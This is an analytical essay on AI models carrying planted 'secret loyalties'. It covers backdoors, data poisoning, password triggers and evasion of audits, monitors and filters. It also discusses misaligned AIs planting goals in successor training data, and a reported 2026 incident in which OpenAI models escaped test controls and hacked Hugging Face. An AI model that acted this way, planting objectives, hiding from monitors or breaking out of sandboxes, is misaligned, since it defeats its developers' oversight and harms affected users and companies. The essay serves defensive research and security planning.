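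Sceptics can reply that planting seems to get much harder as the behaviour becomes more complex, as the comparison between 1,000 and 60,000 examples suggests, and that more planted data gives a monitor more to catch. The loyalty also became no more reliable between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, although a larger model ought to be better at understanding what its principal wants. And results on persistence vary so much between setups that extrapolating from small models to a leading company's system that pursues a hidden objective strategically is close to guesswork.

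Both readings fit the evidence, partly because breadth can make a hidden objective easier or harder to find. Wide misbehaviour is easier to notice, as Banerjee argued and as Marks's exercise suggests. But a model capable of judging when to act may also be able to tell when someone is testing it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose unwanted behaviour is spread more diffusely through what they have learned.

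Nothing so far suggests that outsiders who can only place text on the web could plant a broad loyalty, so the sceptics have the stronger case there. Their case is weaker for insiders, because Lamerton and Roger worked with models of at most 32 billion parameters, while an executive who planned to misuse his own company's models could use its best ones, along with AI researchers working around the clock.

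How much the gap matters for priority depends on how likely it is that a determined insider could close it. Someone who puts that chance at 60% will give work on broad loyalties twelve times the priority of someone who puts it at 5%, if they agree on everything else. An experiment could narrow the disagreement by measuring how much planted data a loyalty needs as its scope widens, in models several times larger than Lamerton and Roger's. The danger would look much more manageable if the amount kept rising, but sceptics would lose their best argument if a more capable model developed a broad loyalty from a narrow set of examples.

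## Whether planted objectives are easier to defend against than accidental ones

In his May 2026 essay on secretly loyal AIs, Banerjee argued that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than accidental misalignment, the subject of most research on hidden goals in AI. He gave five reasons, all of which depend on a person having planted the loyalty. That person has to use some method, give somebody or something instructions, get into a particular company, risk punishment and choose a principal. Each of these gives defenders an opening that accidental misalignment doesn't.

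### Rehearsing the attack

A defender who knows how an attacker might plant a loyalty can plant one in a test model, study the traces it leaves, and look for them in real models. Banerjee adds that attackers will often want to check that the planting worked, so the loyalty must be detectable to some extent. Defenders can't practice on accidental misalignment like this, because they don't know which goals the next training run will produce.

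Banerjee calls this a weak claim. He says only that a method of planting may come with a method of detection. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues that justifies his caution. They prompted a Google model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to general questions, and removed every overt reference to the country. An OpenAI model trained on those answers still became pro-British. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked couldn't filter out the harmful examples, and paraphrasing every example didn't stop the effect. The researchers couldn't identify what in the data caused it.

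A defender who knows the method may still fail to find traces of it in the data. The finished model was easier to catch, since it named the UK when asked for its favourite country. A model that concealed its loyalty wouldn't give that answer, but no one has shown that such innocent-looking data can teach a model to scheme for a principal.

Attackers can rehearse against an audit too. Suppose an audit misses one disloyal model in five. An attacker with a copy of the audit could make ten versions of his model and use one that passes. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Defenders can keep some tests secret, though that is difficult if the attacker is a senior insider.

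Accidental misalignment involves no such foresight, which makes it easier to defend against in this respect. But training can teach a model concealment without anyone intending it. In a pilot report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. The company had moved away from this practice in newer models.

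### Watching people and catching them

Banerjee expects attackers to use automated AI researchers, because planting a sophisticated loyalty will probably be too hard for one person. The attacker would then have to tell the AI what he wants, in nearly ordinary language and in enough detail for it to act on. A company could look for such requests without understanding everything its AI systems do afterwards.

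Defenders can look for requests to plant an objective in what people write, and there is much less human text to read than AI output. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Defenders can't find accidental misalignment this way, because no one asks for it.

An attacker could get round this defence in several ways. He could claim to be making a model organism, which is a legitimate reason to ask an AI for help with planting a loyalty. A foreign service that had stolen a capable model could run it on its own computers, where the company keeps no logs. An attacker could also tamper with the monitor. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of robustness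 that testers might miss it.

The most serious gap is that a chief executive who controls the monitoring can exempt himself from it. Reading staff messages is therefore a good defence against engineers, but it works poorly against the chief executive unless the records go to somebody he can't dismiss.

Catching a human attacker also does more good than catching a misaligned model. The company can fire him, prosecutors can charge him, and other companies can refuse to hire him. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence that the new one won't have a hidden objective. If training itself produced the unwanted goal, another run may produce a similar one for the same reasons.

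Suppose that each attempt by an attacker has a 10% chance of success and a 60% chance of getting him caught and locked out for good. Otherwise it comes to nothing and he tries again. His chance of ever succeeding is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60) ≈ 14%

Suppose each generation of models has a 10% chance of acquiring a dangerous accidental goal that nobody notices. Over ten generations, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a single attacker has about a 14% chance of successfully planting a hidden objective, planted objectives are much easier to defend against, but this advantage shrinks as the number of attackers grows. With five attackers working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54%.

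The calculation also assumes that getting caught stops an attacker. Banerjee concedes that this is less true of foreign intelligence services, which are hard to expel from a network or prosecute. A chief executive can lose his job only if the evidence reaches a board willing to remove him.

### Checking one company's model against another's

If somebody has made Anthropic's model loyal to him, OpenAI's model probably isn't also loyal to him, because he would have had to compromise both companies. Banerjee suggests that a government that suspected one model could have Claude, Gemini and GPT work on the same problem and check each other's answers.

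Accidental misalignment may affect all companies at once, because alignment is about equally difficult for everyone. Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of producing a dangerous model. If an attacker has to succeed separately at each company, the chance of compromising all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the 20% is instead the chance that alignment is too hard for anybody, all three fail together 20% of the time. The true figure may lie between these two, since Banerjee allows that one company might solve a moderately hard alignment problem while others don't.

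Planted objectives aren't fully independent either. Companies train on much of the same public text, so poisoned web pages could plant the same simple backdoor in several models. A broad loyalty is much less likely to spread this way.

Comparison also works poorly when disloyal behaviour is rare. Suppose a secretly loyal model serves its principal in one task in 10,000, and honest models disagree with each other in 5% of tasks. In a million tasks, investigators would have to find about 100 suspicious disagreements among 50,000 ordinary ones. They could check fewer disagreements by looking only at tasks where a likely principal has something to gain.

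The comparison fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other company's model can check its work. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead, because AI progress will speed up. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies expect an early advantage in automated research to become a lasting lead. Attackers would also find it easiest to pass a loyalty on to later models once research was automated, so this defence might disappear when it was most needed.

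### A short list of suspects

An auditor looking for accidental misalignment doesn't know what the goal might be, but one looking for a secret loyalty can at least list the people and states an attacker might want the model to serve. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials in powerful states and the leaders of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training adds perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones.

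Suppose that an auditor holds 1,000 test conversations about each principal, and that a loyal model gives itself away in one relevant conversation in 1,000. The chance of at least one revealing conversation is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Raising that to 95% takes about 3,000 conversations per principal. The table's last column assumes an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of conversations.

| Principals | Conversations for a 63% chance | Conversations for a 95% chance | False alarms in the smaller test |
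|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 250 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 million | 6 million | 20,000 |

A company whose AI systems already produce tens of millions of transcripts a week could manage even 6 million short conversations. False alarms are the bigger problem. The auditor should expect about one true flag and ten false ones for the real principal, and ten false ones for each other candidate. Chance variation would easily hide that difference.

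A 1% error rate may be optimistic. Lamerton and Roger, who made the models loyal to a politician, checked 50 of their automatic judge's verdicts by hand and found five wrong, all of them false alarms. An auditor can filter out many false alarms by comparing several people, as the two did with their politicians.

If a secret loyalty activates only on a signal that the auditor doesn't have, no number of conversations will reveal it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* acknowledges that a list of principals is less useful against such loyalties. It adds that each search takes a lot of work, because the auditor has to test many situations and tell systematic favouritism from noise.

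Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows that testing possible principals by name may not be enough. An automated auditor compared the real principal with four other politicians, without knowing what circumstances triggered the loyalty, and found no meaningful difference between them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* therefore proposes testing combinations of principals and circumstances, with perhaps 20 long automated audits for each. With 100 possible circumstances, that makes 50,000 audits for 25 principals and 4 million for 2,000. Lamerton and Roger call such a brute-force search computationally prohibitive and suggest starting with the most plausible combinations.

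A careless attacker would make the list easier to use. When Lamerton and Roger trained a version of the model less selectively, the loyalty spread to other politicians, mostly ones with similar politics. It appeared in 19 of 100 conversations about the wrong politician, though they thought the true figure was probably nearer 13. An auditor might catch such a model by testing one politician from each political camp.

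A model loyal to a real person has another weakness, because it has to recognise its principal and find out what he wants. Defenders can impersonate him and watch how the model responds, though a password would make this much harder. The principal may also have money, lawyers and the authority to cancel an audit, and he can use them to help the model. Nobody would do this for an AI with strange goals of its own.

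The list of suspects gives defenders an advantage against a loyalty that shows itself without a secret signal, especially loyalty to a head of state or a company leader. It offers little protection against a loyalty that needs a secret signal, and it misses any attacker who serves someone not on the list.

### What carries over between the two problems

Much of the work on one problem also helps with the other.

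| Work | Use against planted objectives | Use against accidental misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden goals | Direct | Direct |
| Tools that read a model's internals | Direct | Direct |
| Model organisms | Direct, since a person plants the flaw in both cases | Depends on how closely accidental goals resemble planted ones |
| Access controls and records for training | Direct | Mainly when a misaligned AI tampers with training |
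| Tests for loyalty to named people | Direct | Only for accidental loyalties |
| Watching staff and punishing attackers | Direct | None |
| Training that gives models the intended goals | Mixed | Direct |

Tools that inspect a model's internal activity carry over well from accidental to planted objectives, because a secretly loyal model and an accidentally misaligned one may both have to judge whether it is safe to act. That judgement may leave traces in the model's internal activity even when it decides to wait. A model that acts on its planted objective only after receiving a password may do no such reasoning until then, so inspection before release could find nothing.

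Results from model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, carry over less reliably. Anthropic used them in the Opus 4 report to support its claim that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. Its audit included well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction, and the methods had been enough to catch the planted flaws in two earlier exercises. Anthropic called this prima facie evidence that the audit could find such behaviour, but conceded that good model organisms are difficult to make and that misalignment could take many other forms. Standard evaluations have since failed to identify a model that Anthropic researchers deliberately misaligned, so catching the flaws in two model organisms was weak grounds for confidence about the next model.

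Progress in alignment may make planted objectives more dangerous. Better methods for giving models the goals their developers intend reduce accidental misalignment, but a dishonest executive could use the same methods to make a planted loyalty more reliable. If alignment research succeeds, planted objectives could therefore become a larger share of the remaining risk.

### When a misaligned AI does the planting

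An accidentally misaligned model could plant a goal in its successor by tampering with the successor's training, so planted and accidental goals are not always separate problems. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the main kinds of attacker, and Forethought adds that such an AI might work with an insider or a foreign power.

Anthropic examined the case in which Opus 4 was helping to write or edit training data for later models and used the opportunity to give them a goal of its own. Opus 4 would have had to change enough data to affect the next model while keeping each example subtle and the total amount of suspicious data small. Anthropic judged that this would take a moderate number of misaligned actions of moderate difficulty. It then rated three reasons to think the danger was low:

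| Reason for reassurance | Strength, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 showed essentially no sign of wanting a misaligned and deceptive successor | Strong |
| Automatic filters covered much of the training data, though not all, and staff checked samples by hand | Moderate |
| The successor would face better audits than Opus 4 had | Weak |

A single odd conversation wouldn't have been enough, because one transcript couldn't produce the amount of data needed. Anthropic also doubted that undetectably subtle data could do acute harm. The data would have to compete with ordinary training, and Anthropic believed it would work only if the old and new models had the same starting point. Draganov's team has since weakened the objection about starting points by passing a fondness for Britain between models from different companies. The objection about ordinary training still stands, and a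 fondness for Britain is very different from a plan to deceive auditors.

The strong rating depended on Opus 4's apparent lack of dangerous goals, and Anthropic expected that models might relatively soon be able to subvert many of its alignment assessments. Opus 4 was also unreliable on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, so the 2025 ratings are weak evidence about newer models. The report also excluded threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing is central, so it didn't assess the risk of an executive ordering the same tampering.

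Most of Banerjee's reasons fail when the planter is an AI. There is no human instruction for a monitor to find, and the AI may not be acting for anyone on the list of principals. Several companies could have the same problem at once. Withdrawing the model that planted the objective would help, but the next training run might produce another model that does the same.

A company can still rehearse this attack with a deliberately misaligned model in a simulated training system, and it can guard the successor's data, scores, instructions and weights, where tampering has to happen. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that an AI with authority over research could also favour designs that are harder to monitor. That would look like an ordinary research decision, and guarding the training data wouldn't catch it.

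### Whether an easier problem deserves more effort

Easier defence can raise or lower a problem's priority. Suppose that planted loyalties have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that doubling the present effort would remove 10% of the expected harm. In the formula for marginal priority, p × s is then 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003. If defence is three times as easy, doubling the effort removes 30%, and p × s rises to 0.009. But if defence is so easy that companies reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1% without prompting, p × s is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, the same as at first. H and E are the same in all three cases.

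Banerjee isn't confident that companies are already doing the necessary monitoring, logging and security work. If they aren't, the high-return case fits better for now. Testing models for loyalty to 25 named people or comparing several companies' models doesn't need a scientific breakthrough, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that technical researchers should work on such defences now. The returns should fall once good tests exist and companies use them, and a large permanent research field might then add little on those parts of the problem.

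The harder cases are loyalties activated by a secret signal, leaders who control the monitoring, and misaligned AIs that plant their own goals. Banerjee's comparison gives little reason to expect easy progress on these. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from outsiders and junior staff can reasonably conclude that planted objectives are easier to defend against than accidental ones, but that advantage should carry much less weight for someone who worries mainly about chief executives.

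## Whether ordinary security would be enough

Anyone who plants an objective in a model has to change its training data, the scores it learns from, its weights, or the copy that customers use. A sceptic can therefore argue that planted objectives are an ordinary security problem, and one that companies already have commercial reasons to prevent, since customers would abandon a model that turned out to work for a foreign government. On this view, a company that secures its systems properly has little need of specialists in hidden objectives.

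AI companies have made part of this argument themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended two-party control for every system used to develop, train and run advanced models. Under two-party control, nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Big technology companies already worked this way, and Anthropic thought smaller AI companies could too. It also expected existing standards for secure software to carry over to models, because it saw making and releasing a model as "almost identical to building software and then deploying it". Those standards provide a chain of custody, a record that ties a released product to whoever built it.

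With these controls in place, a disgruntled engineer couldn't slip a batch of examples into the training data without recruiting or deceiving a colleague. That would stop many attackers. But the sceptic must also assume that companies will install the controls and that no one can plant a hidden objective without breaching them, and neither assumption is safe.

### Why integrity lags behind

Security specialists usually divide their work into three aims:

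- Confidentiality means keeping secrets secret. For an AI company, the worst failure would be the theft of a model's weights.
- Integrity means that nobody alters data or systems without authorisation. A planted backdoor is a failure of integrity.
- Availability means that a service works when people need it. An attacker who floods a data centre with traffic reduces availability.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies and governments neglect integrity. An outage immediately costs a company revenue, so market incentives are enough to protect availability. Confidentiality gets growing attention, partly because the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft. No equivalent framework existed for integrity when Banerjee and Aarne wrote. Companies may not be free to share information about data poisoning, because existing exemptions from competition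 law don't necessarily cover it.

They concede that companies have similar reputational reasons to prevent failures of integrity. A sceptic can fairly ask why those reasons aren't enough. One reason is that customers can't see integrity. They notice an outage within minutes, but a bank choosing between two coding models can't tell which has the cleaner training history, so it can't reward the company that spent more on integrity. A company could also spend very little on integrity and go years without a visible failure.

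Defences against theft only partly protect against sabotage. Restricting access keeps out both thieves and saboteurs. A company can also catch thieves by watching for very large files leaving its network, but that won't catch someone who adds a few hundred documents to a dataset. Some tampering is easy to detect, though. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record its error each time, so damaging the weights directly would cause a sudden jump in the error. Banerjee writes in a separate essay on integrity that it wouldn't be surprising if developers were moving so fast that they skipped these checks.

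Banerjee and Aarne want to build integrity into existing security standards instead of creating a separate one, which is close to what the sceptic recommends. They propose three levels of protection, each designed to stop a stronger attacker:

| Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| Many foreign intelligence services, in a standard operation | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
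| The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000, for several years | Near $1 billion |

Known engineering practice can handle the attackers in the top row. Banerjee and Aarne expect that protection against the other two will need further research before companies can rely on it, and they consider states the most likely attackers. Ordinary security, in the sense the sceptic usually means, therefore protects better against the less likely attackers than against the more likely ones.

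### Plans A, B and C

Davidson's January 2026 note for Forethought sorts companies into three situations by how well they have secured their models. Banerjee and Aarne describe many of the same security measures and explain why they are expensive.

| Situation | What the company does | Main added cost | Danger left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Audits the finished model | Computing time and auditors | Someone replaces the audited model with a disloyal one |
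| Plan B | Also stops anyone from swapping the model or its standing instructions | Approval rules and regular checks | Someone adds poisoned data that nobody has recorded |
| Plan A | Also records all training data so that nobody can alter the record | A big engineering project and slower research | Poisoned data that looks harmless |

Davidson suspects that the leading companies are in Plan C now. In that situation, an attacker can train a disloyal model separately and swap it for the one that passed the audit, without needing to poison anything. Customers would then be using a model that was never audited, so even a good audit wouldn't protect them.

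Moving to Plan B would cost the company comparatively little. It computes a fingerprint of the approved weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and regularly checks that the model it is running has the same fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne would also require several people to approve each release, and a log of who approved it and which tests the model passed. The fingerprint is much less useful during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

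Under Plan B, an attacker inside the company can still add data without leaving a trace. Davidson thinks even the most serious attacks could plausibly succeed under this plan, including a loyalty triggered by a password. He regards Plan B as at most a stopgap while companies build Plan A.

Plan A costs more because of the staff work it requires. Staff have to record where each web page came from and when, which model wrote each artificial example, and every edit or filter along the way, and several people have to approve any change to a dataset. AI systems also produce training material during training, so the records have to be updated as it runs. Storing the text adds little to the cost. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that a model with 5 trillion parameters would train on about 100 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is 400 terabytes, which fits on a few dozen hard drives. They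 warn that many measures like this record-keeping and approval slow people down so much that companies don't adopt them.

They would also like companies to save the weights at every training step, which Plan A doesn't require. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the same model takes 10 terabytes, so 100,000 copies would take a million terabytes, 2,500 times as much space as the text.

A reliable record of the training data does offer a new way to find backdoors. Banerjee suggests running the entire dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If an attacker used ordinary examples to teach the model to react to a phrase, that phrase is somewhere in the data and will trigger the misbehaviour again. The test would take a lot of computation, since even reading a text takes roughly a third as much as training on it. The company would also need some idea of what misbehaviour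 to look for, although Banerjee thinks only a few kinds are truly dangerous. Without a tamper-proof record the test proves little, because the attacker could have removed the examples after training.

Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A in time, because he expects that AI systems capable enough to make poisoning catastrophic could also speed up the engineering that Plan A requires. If superhuman AI arrives within the next few years, he thinks Plan B is more likely.

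Most of the danger could still lie in the less likely situations. Suppose that, when the danger arrives, a company has a 55% chance of being in Plan A, 30% of being in Plan B and 15% of being in Plan C, and that an attack would succeed with a probability of 1%, 6% and 15% respectively. The total risk is

0.55 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% + 0.15 × 15% ≈ 4.6%

Plan A is the most likely situation, but it accounts for only about an eighth of this risk. Guaranteeing Plan A would cut the risk by nearly four-fifths, to 1%. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, the sceptic is correct that better security would do the most good. That companies will probably install it is still not a good reason to stop worrying.

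### Filtering a billion documents

A record preserves the training data, poison included. To keep poison out, the company has to recognise it.

Suppose a company collects a billion documents, including 250 planted by an attacker, the number that was enough to create a simple backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. A filter that catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would leave two or three of the planted documents. That is far too few for the backdoor to work, since even 100 failed in that experiment. The filter would also remove a million clean documents. Losing a thousandth of the collection matters little, unless the removed documents are mostly one valuable kind of text, such as writing about computer security.

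The filter is much less useful for detecting that an attack took place, which the company would like to know because the attacker may try again. Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is planted, and reading all the flagged documents at five minutes each would take one person about 42 years of full-time work. Someone who read a random thousand of them would have about a 22% chance of coming across even one planted document, and might not recognise it. The 100 trillion tokens in Banerjee and Aarne's estimate would make about 100 billion documents of a thousand tokens each, and the same filter would wrongly flag 100 million of those. Companies already face a similar problem with their own AI agents. At Anthropic, for example, people read only a tiny share of the transcripts that monitors flag.

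If the attacker expects the filter, he can plant 25,000 documents so that 250 get past it. For a filter that catches 99.9%, Banerjee and Aarne calculate that the attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training text in their example. But a bigger attack is easier to notice. If 25,000 of the billion documents are planted, a random sample of 1,000 flagged documents would contain about 24 of them. A modest sample could therefore expose an attacker who planted enough documents to succeed.

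This works only if the filter still catches 99% against someone trying to evade it. If an attacker can study the filter and write documents that pass, 250 may be enough again. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to keep filters secret, even from most of their own staff, and to test them by planting known bad examples. They admit that secrecy slows the work and gives a lot of power to the few people who understand the whole filter, one of whom could be the attacker.

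### Gaps that good security leaves

Two-party control protects a company's own systems, but an attacker can poison public web text without breaking into them, because the company collects that text itself. The defences against this are filtering the data and later training, which may remove some of the poison's effects. So far, poisoned web text looks like a plausible way to plant a simple backdoor but not a broad loyalty. Data bought from outside suppliers raises the same problem. Banerjee and Aarne would check it with extra care, but they think more research is needed before a supplier can convincingly show that its data is clean.

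Company leaders are harder to guard against, because their access is legitimate and they can override the controls. Their jobs will also be among the last to disappear once AI automates research, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Under two-party control, the colleague who approves an executive's request may be someone the executive can fire. The commercial incentive to pay for security fails here too, since it would restrain the same leaders who decide whether to buy it. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues recommend "zero-trust" rules for access to training, which means checking every request, including those from executives.

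Training data that looks harmless can get past filters and go unnoticed in records. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 90 details that matched Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator of the first film, although its training data contained no examples of this.

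A filter that looks for bad documents would find none in such data, and running the data through the finished model again might not reveal the signal. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects these attacks, or the kind that passed on a fondness for owls or the United Kingdom. A good record of where data came from would still help after an attack is discovered, because investigators could identify who supplied the data and train a new model without it.

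An attacker with access to the training of the AI systems that filter data and monitor other models may be able to compromise those systems too.

### How far to trust the companies' security

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. Most of the blame fell on a highly capable model that OpenAI had never released.

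Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the attack, but OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

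Pistillo and colleagues report a series of such incidents in 2026, involving all the leading AI companies. AI agents that the companies were using internally slipped out of their control, and some tried to hack government websites.

As far as anyone knows, nobody planted an objective in any of these cases, and OpenAI concluded that its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The incidents still cast doubt on the sceptic's assumption that companies will protect what they have strong reasons to protect. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to secure its research systems, and it had warning signs, but its security still failed. A patient insider who took care not to leave such signs would probably have found it easier to get past that security.

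This evidence has limits. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test of hacking, and they were far better at hacking than most employees are. A test environment also isn't the system that holds the training data, and a company usually tightens its security after an embarrassing breach. The incidents are good evidence that nobody should assume strong security at AI companies in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, when companies will have better defences and attackers will have better hacking tools.

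### Whether the answer is simply more security

The sceptic can accept all of this and reply that it is a reason to spend more on security rather than on research into hidden objectives. For companies in Plan C, the sceptic is right. Davidson calls that situation "a pure infosec problem" (infosec means information security). A specialist in secret loyalties would have been little help to OpenAI in June 2026 compared with someone who followed up the warning signs.

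The reply is weaker once a company has to decide which protections to adopt. Davidson gives the example of research showing that defenders can win only if they record all training data. Companies would then have to start recording well before the danger arrives. If research instead showed that attackers gain a big advantage from practising against a company's audits, the company should keep the details of its audits from most of its staff. Experiments could also push companies to act. Davidson suggests building a model that passes national-security secrets to a foreign adversary, so that executives can see what a swapped model could do.

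Banerjee and Aarne propose government exercises in which experts try to compromise AI companies. They would split each exercise in two, because teams that specialise in breaking into networks usually know little about attacking a model's training, and vice versa. Their precedent is a classified American exercise in 1997, in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and still found the country's defences inadequate. A similar exercise at an AI company would directly test the sceptic's assumption that ordinary security would be enough.

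*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, argues that secret loyalties need technical solutions because they are designed to escape public scrutiny. A sceptic can fairly answer that access controls and tamper-proof logs are technical solutions too, if the attacker is an engineer or a criminal. That answer is poor when the attacker is an executive who can order exceptions, because the remedy then depends partly on who controls the logs, which better access controls and audit techniques don't settle. An audit by outsiders still has the advantage of examining the finished model, so it can find a loyalty even if every earlier protection failed.

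The reply also treats money and people as interchangeable. A company in Plan C with a million dollars should probably spend it on fingerprint checks and approval rules before research on broad loyalties. But an academic who studies machine learning can't install those checks at OpenAI, and may not be good at designing them. He can find out whether harmless-looking data could carry a broad loyalty, or whether a filter still works against someone trying to evade it. A company planning its security for 2028 would need to know both.

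## How much is being done, and where more effort would count

How much that academic could add depends on how many people are already working on the problem. Those who want more work on planted objectives think hardly anyone is. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues call the threat "neglected but tractable". According to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, "very few people" work on the problem. Banerjee and Aarne judge four kinds of defence significantly underdeveloped: secure infrastructure, audits of data, audits of models, and monitoring that blocks harmful behaviour while a model is running. They doubt that market incentives alone will pay for the research.

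All of these sources have a stake in the answer. Formation Research was recruiting its founding team when it made the claim, and the others work on the problem. They still deserve some weight, because people in a small field usually know who else is in it. But someone who counts differently can easily get a number ten times larger.

### Many people study backdoors

Most of the existing work concerns fixed triggers. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) covers 183 papers on defending models against backdoors, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. Those conferences published seven such papers from 2018 to 2020, compared with 51 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. If each paper took one person-year, which is a guess, about 50 people worked full-time on backdoor defence in each of those last two years. This estimate excludes papers on attacks and papers published elsewhere.

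American intelligence agencies have paid for this research too. IARPA, which funds research on their behalf, launched a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in AI models, and in 2022 extended it to removing them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), has about 70 authors from universities, companies and government laboratories.

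It is less clear how much this work has done for the models that matter here. Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail photographs. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences on a harder collection of more than a million photographs, only one blocked the backdoors without ruining the models' accuracy.

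TrojAI had a similar problem. It began with image classifiers and could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of one in 2023. Its teams found that a detection method that worked for images often failed for text, and that nobody could be sure they had completely removed a backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a signal can be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation. TrojAI also focused on finished models and did not cover detecting poisoned training data.

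*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors as extensively studied and cites a benchmark of over 200 experiments, but finds that this work does not explain why some harmful behaviours are easier to plant than others.

Kwon and colleagues want researchers to test the past decade's backdoor defences on secretly loyal models. Until that happens, we won't know how much of the research on those defences should count as work on secret loyalties. The 2026 results on removing unknown backdoors by planting and removing known ones suggest that some of it should count.

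### Few people study loyalties

Kwon and nine co-authors wrote the May 2026 agenda, and several of them are better known for other work. Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties. Lamerton began with a six-week pilot, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, funded the finished study, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

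More people are starting to work on planted hidden objectives. MATS's page *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* advertises a stream of its training programme for AI safety researchers in which the two supervise newcomers. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI conferences, accepted the paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A fair guess is that twenty people now work on the problem full time, though the number could be as low as ten or as high as forty.

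Other researchers look for hidden goals in AI models, however the goals got there. AI companies now employ people to do this before each major release, and philanthropists pay for some of this work. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a $40 million call for proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy, covering 21 topics. Two of the topics concern models that fake good behaviour or hide dangerous abilities, and an even split would give those two about $3.8 million.

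Work on broad loyalties is therefore neglected, but work on fixed triggers is not. Audits are partly neglected, because many people work on them but few test for loyalty to a named person. The figure of 20 people is the wrong one to use when arguing for work on backdoors in general.

### What experts thought in 2025

O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. For importance, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. For tractability, they scored whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores.

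| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Finding unmeasured or latent abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 6 or 7 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.0 | 4 |

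The fifteen most promising areas all scored at least 17. Respondents who rated supply-chain integrity and the detection of poisoned data considered both important, but they were, on average, neutral about whether spending $10 million would lead to progress, so neither area made the list.

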